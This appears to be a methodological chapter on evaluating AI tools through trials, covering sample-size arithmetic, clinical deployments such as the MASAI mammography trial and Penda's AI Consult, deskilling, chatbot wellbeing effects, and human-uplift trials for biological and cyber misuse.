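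| Change in accuracy, in points | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice is right | +12 | +6 |
| When the advice is wrong | −40 | −10 |
| Average if the AI errs 10% of the time | +6.8 | +4.4 |
| Average if the AI errs 20% of the time | +1.6 | +2.8 |

At an error rate of one in six, the groups gain equally, so a study would find no link between experience and gain. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has shown that it accounts for Yu and colleagues' finding.

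### Skill in the subject and skill with AI

"Experience" can mean several things, including knowledge of the subject and skill with AI. Subject knowledge mainly helps people catch the AI's errors, while skill with AI mainly helps them get and understand its correct answers. An election clerk who has never used a chatbot would probably notice a wrong registration deadline, but might ask a vague question and get a useless answer. A student who uses chatbots every day might get a clear answer but not realize it was wrong.

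The two kinds of skill also change at different speeds. One researcher at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would probably gain little from it, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning. A trial that recruits only by profession could therefore go out of date even if the AI stayed the same. The distinction matters in trials of misuse too, where a novice in biology may be an expert with chatbots.

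Job titles and years of work are rough measures of subject skill. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (Molins, Macià and colleagues, 2008) compared 21 radiologists who regularly read mammograms and worked without AI. Those who read more than 5,000 a year were not significantly more accurate than those who read fewer. Radiologists over 45 had higher specificity than younger ones (68% against 58%) but lower sensitivity (81% against 90%), so age seemed to be linked more to flagging fewer mammograms than to skill.

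A short unaided test, using cases that don't appear in the trial, measures participants' skill in the subject more directly. To measure skill with AI, researchers can have participants use a chatbot for an unrelated task, such as planning a train journey with several constraints, and score the result.

### Stratifying the trial

To compare groups fairly, researchers should define them before the trial. One cut-off for subject skill and one for skill with AI create four groups. Within each group, researchers randomly assign half the people to the AI, for example by shuffling two AI places and two control places for every four people who join. This method, called *stratified randomization*, prevents chance imbalances such as most of the experts getting the AI.

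The analysis then has to test the difference between the groups' effects:

**Difference between effects = (novices with AI − novices without) − (experts with AI − experts without)**

It is a common mistake to test each group separately and conclude that the AI helps only the group whose gain is significant. If the AI raises novices' accuracy by 6 points and experts' by 4, each with a standard error of 2.5, only the novices' gain is significant. But the difference between the gains is 2 points with a standard error of 3.5, which is not significant. In the Singapore mammography study, residents' gains in sensitivity were significant and consultants' were not, which does not by itself show that the AI helped residents more.

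### Why group differences need such large samples

Suppose a trial has N people, half with the AI and half without, and that individual results have a variance of σ². The average of N/2 people has a variance of 2σ²/N, and the difference between two such averages has twice that:

**Variance of the average effect = 4σ²/N**

Now split the trial into equal numbers of novices and experts. Each group has N/2 people, so the variance of the effect within each group is 8σ²/N. Subtracting one group's effect from the other's adds their variances:

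**Variance of the difference between effects = 16σ²/N**

The variance is four times as large, so the standard error is twice as large. Detecting a difference between groups that is as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people. Detecting a difference half that size requires halving the standard error again, which takes another fourfold increase, or 16 times as many people in total.

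The table applies this to a trial with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, in which each person gives one answer and about half the answers are right.

| What the researchers want to detect | Example (novices, experts) | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| An average effect of 10 points | +10, +10 | 784 |
| A 10-point difference between groups | +15, +5 | 3,136 |
| A 5-point difference between groups | +12.5, +7.5 | 12,544 |

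Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 trials with researchers, and the median sample was 110 people. Under the same assumptions, a trial of that size could reliably detect only average effects of at least 27 points and differences between groups of at least 53 points. Many published claims that AI helps novices more, or that it helps everyone equally, are probably based on too few people.

A study needs fewer people if each person works both with and without the AI, though the fourfold ratio stays the same if people are the main source of chance error. Collecting several answers from each person also helps.

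A trial in which only 10% of participants are experts needs about 2.8 times as many people to detect the same difference as one with equal numbers of experts and non-experts. It is therefore usually better to recruit equal numbers, even if experts are rare among the product's users, and correct for their overrepresentation afterwards.

### Reweighting the results

To correct for the mix of users, researchers multiply each group's rate by its share of use in the target population and add the results:

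**Harm rate in the population = novices' share × novices' rate + experts' share × experts' rate**

Suppose novices suffer 4 harms per 100 uses and experts suffer 1. In a trial with equal groups, the average would be 2.5. If novices make up nine-tenths of use in the target population, the expected rate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1, or 3.7. To estimate net harm, researchers do the same calculation for people without the AI and subtract the result from 3.7.

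Reweighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because it now depends mostly on half the participants. If both groups' rates have the same standard error, the trial would need about 64% more people to estimate the 3.7 as precisely as the 2.5.

Each group's share must be its share of uses, not of users. If experts are a tenth of the users but each asks nine times as many questions as a novice, they account for half of all uses, and the expected rate is again 2.5. The shares also change over time, for example when a product first sold to hospitals becomes available to patients.

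The calculation assumes that novices in the trial resemble novices in the population in every way that affects harm. This can fail if the trial recruited them from an online panel and they are unusually good with chatbots. Grouping people by skill with AI as well helps, but it leaves fewer people in each group. Reweighting also can't cover people who were missing from the trial altogether. If no one in it was under 18, it provides no direct evidence about children, and any rate for them is a guess.

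Behaviour within each group also has to stay the same. Novices who check every answer during a one-hour trial may stop checking after a month, and an update to the AI may change how often it errs and how convincing its errors are. If the trial used planted errors, researchers first have to average the harm rates for right and wrong advice, weighted by how often the AI gives each in real use.

Finally, the trial's tasks have to match the other users' tasks. In this invented example, two-thirds of the trial's tasks were simple, which gives the average rates of 4 and 1 used above.

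| Harms per 100 uses | Simple tasks | Complex tasks | Average in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Experts | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

If half the tasks in real use are complex, novices' rate rises to 5 and experts' to 1.25. If novices account for nine-tenths of use, the expected rate is about 4.6 instead of 3.7. But novices and experts may bring different tasks. If only 20% of novices' tasks are complex, compared with 90% of experts', the expected rate is about 3.1. Researchers therefore need the share of use for each combination of user and task, which they usually have to get from records of how people use the product.

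## Running trials in live use

Most of the studies described so far end with a decision about a written case or an old scan. To find out whether an AI prevents or causes damage, researchers have to follow people who use it in real work. The less a study interferes with that work, the easier it is to arrange, but the more room it leaves for other explanations of the result.

### Watching without assigning

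In *silent running*, the AI analyses real cases as they arrive, but staff and patients don't see its output. Researchers then compare the output with what staff decided and what happened to the patients. This can show whether the AI handles the messy records of a working clinic, with no risk that bad advice hurts anyone. Its main weakness is that researchers can't learn how people would respond to the output.

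*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of AI Consult at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the notes that clinicians type during a visit, and gives a green, yellow or red signal. For about ten weeks, half the clinicians saw these signals, while for the other half the tool only logged them. At first, 35 to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so showing the alerts made little difference. In the group that saw them, the share fell to 20% only after Penda made the tool more reliable and started coaching clinicians. Researchers who had only run the tool silently, and assumed that clinicians would act on its alerts, would have wrongly predicted a benefit from the first day.

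A *before-and-after comparison* measures the same outcome before and after staff start using the AI. It can show that the outcome changed, but not that the AI caused the change, because other things may have changed at the same time. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines at Penda rose from 40%, the national baseline, to over 90% within a year after Penda introduced an older system of automatic reminders, but Penda was also running other quality programmes that year.

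*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomized trial of a wellbeing app for students. Loneliness fell over the semester among students who used the app, but it also fell, by less, among those who didn't. Researchers who had only compared app users before and after would have attributed the whole decline to the app. If researchers measure an outcome several times before the AI is introduced, they can see whether it was already rising or falling.

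### Assigning the AI by site or by person

Managers who have already decided to introduce an AI everywhere can still learn about its effects by introducing it in stages. In a *staggered introduction*, also called a stepped-wedge trial, researchers randomly choose the order in which sites start using it.

| | January–February | March–April | May–June | July–August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics 1–4 | No AI | AI | AI | AI |
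| Clinics 5–8 | No AI | No AI | AI | AI |
| Clinics 9–12 | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI |

Each clinic is compared with itself before it had the AI, and the clinics still waiting show what would have happened without it. This can prove that the AI caused a change if the analysis separates the AI's effect from other changes over time. Those changes are the main threat to the result, because AI use rises with every period. If a flu outbreak causes more complications in July and August, when every clinic has the AI, researchers could wrongly attribute the increase to the AI. The usual analysis removes such trends by assuming that they affect all clinics alike.

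Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning some clinics to have the AI throughout the trial and others to go without it, because both groups then go through the same months. The main weakness of this design is the small number of clinics.

The later trial of AI Consult, described below, shows how much information a trial can lose by randomizing clinics instead of clinicians. Its researchers planned for 100 clinicians with about 90 patients each and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.006. If they had randomized the 16 clinics, with about 580 patients in each and the same ρ, the design effect would have been about 4.3. The trial's 9,347 patients would then have provided as much information as about 2,200 independent patients, rather than about 6,200.

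Randomizing individual patients gives the most precise answer, but its main weakness is carry-over from one patient to the next. Carry-over matters less when the AI does much of its work before any clinician is involved, for example by sorting mammograms. Randomizing clinicians gives up some precision to prevent carry-over, although colleagues can still talk to each other.

### The MASAI trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the main result of Sweden's MASAI trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI, and they excluded 19 from the analysis.

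In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers over two years. The counts in the table come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and the group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

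| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The noninferiority margin was 20%, so the trial passed because the upper end was below 1.20. Anyone can rebuild this interval from the counts:

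1. Divide the rates: 1.55 ÷ 1.76 = 0.88.
2. Find the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm: √(1/82 + 1/93) = 0.151.
3. Multiply by 1.96 and undo the logarithm: e^(1.96 × 0.151) = 1.35.
4. Divide and multiply the ratio by this number: 0.88 ÷ 1.35 = 0.65, and 0.88 × 1.35 = 1.18 (with unrounded figures).

The number of women hardly enters the calculation. The precision of a trial with 106,000 participants depends almost entirely on 175 cancers.

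The trial had so few events that, by the same calculation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper end above 1.20, and the trial would have failed to show noninferiority. If the AI had made no difference, a trial with this many cancers would have had only about a one in four chance of showing noninferiority.

Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial. But the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial does not establish that AI lowers the rate of interval cancers. Researchers would need about 1.1 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%. The differences between types of cancer are even less certain. There were 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes with AI and 59 without, but the confidence interval for that ratio runs from about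 a 51% reduction to an 8% increase.

The evidence that screening with AI finds more cancers is stronger. The sensitivity figures imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without. That is 76 more, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers may be ones that ordinary screening would have caught a round later, in which case the women gained an earlier diagnosis. Some may never have caused trouble, and women with those cancers would have had treatment they didn't need. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity. The trial didn't show whether fewer women will die. Kristina Lång, who led it, has called for studies of later screening rounds to establish the long-term benefits and risks, according to Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*.

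MASAI tested a whole workflow, so it can't separate the possible explanations for its result. Radiologists did 44% less screen reading and may have spent some of the saved time on difficult cases. The AI's marks may have helped them find cancers, or the risk score may have made them look harder at high-risk mammograms. A hospital that buys the same software but uses only the marks, or sets a different score for a second reading, can't assume it will get the same result. An American clinic where one radiologist reads each mammogram can't assume so either, because MASAI compared the AI workflow with reading by two radiologists.

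### A language model in live care

Penda's 2025 rollout, the example of silent running, was also a randomized study of about 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Most staff were clinical officers, who train for three years, serve a one-year internship and treat patients without a doctor. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic the visible version of AI Consult. Physicians who didn't know about the tool then rated the notes from 5,666 visits. During the main period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

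Patients did not clearly benefit. In calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

A more independent trial followed almost immediately, with funding from the Gates Foundation. OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and six Kenyan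 family physicians then judged the reported events. Neither group knew who had used the AI.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospitalizations or deaths | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of treatment failure were 0.77 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This suggests a benefit, although the raw counts slightly favor the control group. The results probably differ because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If Zimmerman's patients were sicker, the AI group would have more failures overall even if the AI helped at both clinics.

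The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it relies on a statistical model to correct an imbalance between the groups. Randomizing within each clinic, as in the earlier rollout, would have reduced that imbalance. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* described the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, without mentioning that the AI group had more failures before adjustment.

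The trial was too small to detect any realistic effect. Agweyu and colleagues had designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, although the same tool had cut treatment errors by only 13% in the rollout. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The team considered extending the trial but decided against it.

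The abstract's claim that the AI "was safe" goes further than the evidence. The interval for the odds of hospitalization or death runs from 70% lower with AI to 94% higher. In their discussion, the researchers warn against treating the lack of an observed difference as evidence of equal safety. They also excluded patients who needed emergency stabilization or immediate referral, for whom a mistake could do the most damage.

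### What zero harms can prove

Reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events to the AI. To see how much reassurance this provides, suppose that the true chance of harm per use is p. The chance of seeing no harm in n independent uses is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation works well once n is above about 30.

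| Uses without harm | Upper 95% bound | Harms this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 4,693, as in the Penda trial | 0.064% | 640 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the trial's result is compatible with up to about 256 serious harms from the AI each year. This figure is too low if patients of the same clinician tend to resemble each other. With a design effect of 1.5, the 4,693 patients count as about 3,100 independent patients, and the upper bound on the rate of serious harm rises to almost 0.1%.

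The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize every harm and attribute it correctly, which is hard when the AI's mistake was to overlook something. A clinician who would have spotted a dangerous symptom may stop looking after seeing a green signal from the AI, and in the records this looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis.

Comparing all serious events in the two groups avoids the attribution problem, but it requires far more people. In the Penda trial, about 0.6 in 1,000 patients died. Detecting a doubling of that rate with 80% power would take about 78,000 patients, or about 118,000 with a design effect of 1.5.

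An earlier review of Penda's records assessed the AI's advice and whether clinicians followed it, the steps before any harm to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians examine 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when clinicians had to click a button to get advice. The AI made a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 visits (7.8%). Clinicians fully or partly adopted it in 67 of these (58%), even though they changed nothing in response to the AI in 62% of all visits. The AI also helped reduce a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 visits.

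Follow-up found no patients harmed by the bad advice. By the same rule, though, finding no harm in 67 cases is compatible with harm in up to about 4.5% of visits in which clinicians adopted the bad advice. Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 visits over those three months. If the reviewed visits were typical, the bad advice could have harmed up to about 75 patients without any harm appearing in the sample.

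### Intermediate outcomes and incident reports

Even trials in live use usually rely on *intermediate outcomes*, the steps that come before damage. In both Penda trials, the clearest improvements were in ratings of clinicians' notes. But AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the 2025 rollout, the typical note had 600 characters with the visible tool and 490 without it. A physician reading the notes can't easily tell whether the examination was better or just recorded more fully.

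The measured effect also depends on who rates the notes. In the rollout, pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on which visits contained errors. When Korom and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rate the notes, the estimated fall in treatment errors was 22%, compared with 13% using physicians' ratings. The model's ratings matched physicians' ratings slightly more often than physicians' ratings matched each other, but they may also have been biased towards notes that a related model had helped to improve.

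Penda's managers tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert. These alerts were a reasonable warning sign of diagnostic errors, which physicians found in 46% of visits that ended in red and 21% of those that ended in green. They were useless for spotting errors in the choice of tests, which occurred in about 30% of visits whatever the colour.

Patients' behaviour can be a misleading measure of care. In the rollout, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere afterwards, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Counting these visits as a sign of bad care would therefore have penalized good prescribing. Some patients presumably wanted an antibiotic and went elsewhere to get one.

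*Incident reports*, in which staff describe harm or a near miss, capture only a small part of the problem. Penda's staff filed 12 during the rollout, seven about the AI group and five about the other, but physicians who read the notes found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without visible alerts. The difference between seven and five reports is therefore not useful evidence of which group was safer.

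The reports are better at revealing how harm happens. One revealed a fault that error rates alone would not have shown. It described the death of an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had raised several red alerts recommending oxygen, but red alerts were not reliably visible at that stage of the rollout, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

### Deciding when to stop

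Researchers running a live trial need a plan for stopping it if the AI seems to be hurting people. In the later Penda trial, the researchers had to report serious events within 48 hours to an independent safety board, which reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend pausing or ending the trial. They set no formal rules for stopping early if the AI showed a benefit.

Under a stopping rule for harm, the board might pause the trial if five or more of the first 500 patients in the AI group have a serious event. At the trial's overall rate of 3.4 per 1,000, the expected number is 1.7, and five or more would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If the AI tripled the rate, there would be five or more only about 58% of the time, so an early review can reliably detect only very large increases in harm.

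More frequent reviews bring more false alarms. If a board tests the results five times at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. To limit this, boards usually require stronger evidence at early reviews. They may reasonably accept weaker evidence for pausing a trial than for claiming a benefit, because restarting a trial is easier than undoing an injury.

Some outcomes appear too late for a trial's monitoring board to act on them. Enrolment in MASAI took 20 months, while interval cancers could appear up to two years after a woman's screening. By the time the board had enough interval cancers to judge, radiologists would have read most of the mammograms. The board of such a trial has to watch early signs instead, such as the numbers of recalls and cancers found at screening.

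### When people lose skill

An AI can also do harm after someone stops using it. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced software that points out polyps. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the change and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

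This was a before-and-after comparison, so the patients or the working conditions may have changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that the AI alone was responsible. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers were surprised that detection rates fell more at centres where they had started higher. Chance alone would tend to produce that pattern, because some of those centres probably had an unusually good few months before the change. The confidence interval matches a calculation that treats all 1,443 procedures as independent, so it may be somewhat too narrow.

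A Norwegian trial designed to test whether doctors lose skill after using AI did not find a loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
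|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before AI. But the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For experienced doctors, the interval in the Norwegian study includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. An editorial on another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a reassuring signal in that study's results. Loss of skill is a plausible harm, but the evidence for it is still weak.

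If it does occur, it also inflates the AI's measured benefit in studies where the same people work with and without it, as noted earlier:

**Measured benefit = true benefit + skill lost through using the AI**

Suppose doctors who have never used an AI find adenomas in 28% of patients, and would find them in 30% with its help. After months of using it, they still find them in 30% with the AI, but in only 22% when they work alone. A crossover study would then measure a benefit of 8 points, although the AI has added only 2 to the doctors' original rate. The Polish centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to AI or no AI after introducing the software, so any comparison between those two sets of procedures could overstate the benefit in the same way.

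A four-week washout may be long enough for people to forget a scan, but those who work with the AI every day between the two sessions get no chance to recover lost skill. In a crossover study of people new to the AI, researchers can check whether those who used it in the first session do worse unaided than those who began without it. For people who already use it, the only fair baseline is a measurement from before they started, or a separate group that never had it.

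### Wellbeing over weeks and months

Loneliness and dependence build up over many conversations, even if no single answer is wrong, so measuring them requires a trial that lasts at least weeks. For the preregistered trial in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked some French adults to have a personal conversation with an AI every day for 28 days, while the control group carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier and less satisfied with life, and had more depressive feelings. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the AI group also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

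This is good evidence that the instruction made people worse off on average. It is weaker evidence about the AI itself, because the control group had no comparable task. Writing about personal problems in a diary every day might have the same effect. Fréget told Fortune that talking to an AI may sometimes prolong rumination. People who choose to confide in a chatbot may also respond differently from people researchers ask to do so.

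The choice of control group matters in live trials too, as a study by MIT and OpenAI shows. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to nine combinations of chatbot and conversation topic. All of them used ChatGPT, by text or by voice. On average, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly, but without a group that didn't use AI, the researchers couldn't rule out other causes, such as holidays.

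The first version of the paper also reported that people who used voice were less lonely than those who typed. The abstract of a revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Participants who chatted for longer were lonelier, but they chose how long to chat, so lonely people may have chatted more. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the required five, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend hours with a chatbot.

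The design of the product probably matters too. The wellbeing app in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* encouraged students to do things with other people, such as expressing gratitude, and its users' loneliness fell faster than the control group's. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment in which an AI that sought a relationship with users lifted their mood for a while but brought no lasting gain in wellbeing. These results can all be true, since the trials tested different products against different alternatives.

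Longer studies are more prone to *attrition*, the loss of participants before the end. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters. Only 439 of them (37%) completed the second survey about a year later. The researchers applied a statistical correction, but it relies on assumptions about why the others left. If, for example, 10% of those who returned had become seriously depressed, the rate among all 1,182 could be anywhere from 4% to 67%, depending on what happened to the 743 who didn't answer.

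## Testing whether frontier models help people cause harm

In the trials described so far, researchers wanted the AI to help. In a trial of misuse, they hope it doesn't. Participants attempt work that resembles part of an attack, some with an AI and some without, and researchers measure the *uplift*, which is the change in people's performance that access to the AI causes:

**Uplift = success rate with the AI − success rate without it**

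When a trial tests whether a model helps people cause harm, a developer preparing a release hopes for a finding of "no significant difference". Small, noisy trials often produce that finding even when there is a real effect.

Researchers learn more by asking how large an uplift is still consistent with the data. They can do this with the noninferiority test described earlier if they count every success as a harm and set the margin M to the largest acceptable uplift. Choosing M is difficult because, as Hong and colleagues point out, there is no consensus on how large an uplift for novices would matter.

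### How large an effect a null result allows

Hong and colleagues' trial of novices in a biology laboratory shows how wide the remaining range can be. The research organization Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025. The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together resembled the laboratory work of producing a virus but used harmless materials, and staff gave no technical instruction.

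Seventy-seven participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet, but the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. Two couriers collected and shuffled the samples from both groups, so the staff who scored them didn't know who had used AI. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the primary outcome.

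The upper limit for the uplift follows from these counts by Newcombe's method, which the researchers used:

1. Calculate a 95% interval for each group's success rate. Wilson's formula gives 2.0 to 12.6% with AI and 2.8 to 14.5% without it.
2. Find how far the rate with AI could be above the observed one: 12.6 − 5.2 = 7.4 points.
3. Find how far the rate without AI could be below the observed one: 6.6 − 2.8 = 3.7 points (with unrounded figures).
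4. Combine the two: √(7.4² + 3.7²) = 8.3 points.
5. Add this to the observed difference: −1.4 + 8.3 = 6.9 points.

The full interval for AI's effect on the success rate runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. An increase of 6.9 points would take the rate from 6.6% to 13.5%, so the trial is compatible with AI doubling the number of novices who succeed. As a ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it, the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The upper end exceeds 2 because the true success rate without AI may be lower than 6.6%. For example, a rise from 4% to 10.5% is a 2.6-fold increase but only 6.5 points.

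The researchers had planned the trial to detect a much larger effect, a rise of almost 22 points. They calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people succeeded without AI. The table shows how many people a similar trial would need for an 80% chance of ruling out various uplifts, assuming that the AI has no effect and that 6.6% of people succeed with or without it.

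| Uplift to rule out | People needed |
|---|---|
| 6.6 points (a doubling) | About 450 |
| 5 points | About 770 |
| 2 points | About 4,800 |
| 1 point | About 19,000 |

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059), and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates became significant only when the researchers left out people who had missed too many sessions, and after that exclusion, randomization no longer fully guards against other differences between the groups. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, though this is weaker evidence than it sounds, since anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. But in a statistical model of people's progress, the estimated probability that AI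 helped was 81 to 96%, depending on the task.

The gain was far larger when novices worked at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biology tasks that required no laboratory work. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had results from experts using only the internet, and novices with the models did better than these experts on three of them. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them.

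One likely reason for the contrast is that laboratory work requires physical skills that are hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Many also made limited use of the AI, and 40% of those who had it never uploaded an image. A trial of written plans may therefore overstate how far novices would get in a laboratory. People more skilled with AI may also be able to do more than a laboratory trial shows.

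The Active Site trial measured uplift for only some of the work needed to make a weapon. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. Even a high success rate would therefore not have meant that novices could make a weapon. Estimating the real danger requires assumptions about everything else an attacker would have to do.

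### When almost nobody succeeds

Rare successes were also a problem in a trial of cyberattacks that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND, a nonprofit research institute. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Its 157 participants, who included both novices and people with technical backgrounds, attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges included three complete simulated attacks.

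Most estimates of uplift for completing an attack were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. If there were 40 novices with AI and 40 without, and about half succeeded, the margin of error would be 22 points. An estimate of 18 points would then be compatible with a loss of 4 points or a gain of 40. An estimate of 5 points from groups of the same size would be compatible with a gain of up to 27. These results would not be enough to show that the AI was safe, or that it helped novices more than technical participants.

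On the harder attacks, almost nobody succeeded with or without AI. This is a *floor effect*, where the task is so difficult that even substantial help leaves the success rate near zero. Such a result doesn't rule out a few successes among many attackers. If none of 78 people with AI completed an attack, then by the rule of three from the previous section, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3.8%, or 38 successes among 1,000 similar people.

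Partial progress is more informative when complete success is rare. In the RAND trial, uplift among novices was strongest on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the AI gave people basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. Novices who completed a challenge also did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but these differences were not significant. Comparing only those who finished can also hide some of the benefit, because AI may enable weaker participants to finish, and they may lower the AI group's average speed.

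The models' safeguards also affected the result. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The RAND trial therefore measured the help people got from models that sometimes refused, whereas the Active Site trial used models with their filters removed. A developer needs a trial without safeguards to decide whether they are necessary, and a trial with safeguards and participants who try to get around them to find out whether they work.

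In June 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that newer AI agents had solved each of the same challenges in under an hour with little human guidance. The upper limit from a trial of people using chatbots doesn't apply to a person who can hand the whole task to an agent.

### What developers publish

Developers also run their own trials but have published few. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic had reported one. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons, either with basic internet resources alone or with an unrestricted version of Claude as well. An outside firm graded the plans. Groups this small can reveal only very large effects. If plans were graded only as successes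 or failures, and one of ten people succeeded without AI, at least six of ten would have to succeed with it for the difference to be statistically significant, even in a one-sided test.

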